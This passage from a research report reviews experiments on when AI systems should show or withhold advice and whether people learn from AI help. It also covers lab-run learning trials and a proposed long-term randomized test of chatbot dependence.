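In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, assistance schedules trained for immediate accuracy led to more accurate answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Some groups achieved synergy, meaning they were more accurate with the AI's help than either people or the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this help, compared with 71.4% for the simulated AI and 59% for people alone.

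But the researchers told the system when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and in those cases the system often showed nothing. A real system would lack this advantage and would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which is a much less dependable guide.

Training schedules to promote learning mostly didn't work. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the later unassisted questions with the learning schedule than with the accuracy schedule (p = 0.02), but even they did no better than people who had always seen a recommendation and explanation. In the second, no schedule trained for learning, or for both goals, led to significantly more learning than any other.

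The researchers point out that the second experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, which left people less time to learn. They also doubt that any of the four kinds of help taught people much. The explanations gave facts about exercises, but the task required weighing a person's goals against their preferences. The contrastive explanations the team tested later suggest that people may learn more from improvements in what an AI explains than from improvements in when it offers help, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

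Withholding advice can also make people less engaged. In *When not to help* (2025), a computer simulation, decisions were right 91% of the time when the AI gave advice selectively, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The simulation assumed that people stop paying attention to an AI that advises them too often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that this holds only for some people. Selective advice kept people who saw themselves as experts willing to engage with the AI, but other people, who probably have the most to learn, became less engaged when it stayed silent.

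### What AI laboratories have measured

AI laboratories have run some trials of what people learn. Google helped run the Eedi maths trial in the UK, and its LearnLM team ran the trial in Sierra Leone. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers was part of Anthropic's research.

Google's trials tested teaching tools in schools, so the results may not apply to someone who asks Gemini for help at home. The programmers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so their results don't show how Anthropic's own model affects its users. None of these trials measured whether ordinary users of a general chatbot become dependent on it over months.

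Measuring skills inside a product doesn't settle this either. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), people on a platform called Vantage work through a task with AI teammates and receive scores from 1 to 4 for skills such as active listening. An AI tool is available throughout the session, so the scores measure what people can do with AI. Measuring what they can do without it would take a separate test.

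A company with millions of users could run such a test more easily than outside researchers. It could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of its chatbot for several months, one that answers directly and one that teaches more, and then ask both groups to judge new claims without AI help. The company could easily find 250 people per version, but it would be much harder to get a representative sample to return for the test and to keep them from using a rival's chatbot during it.
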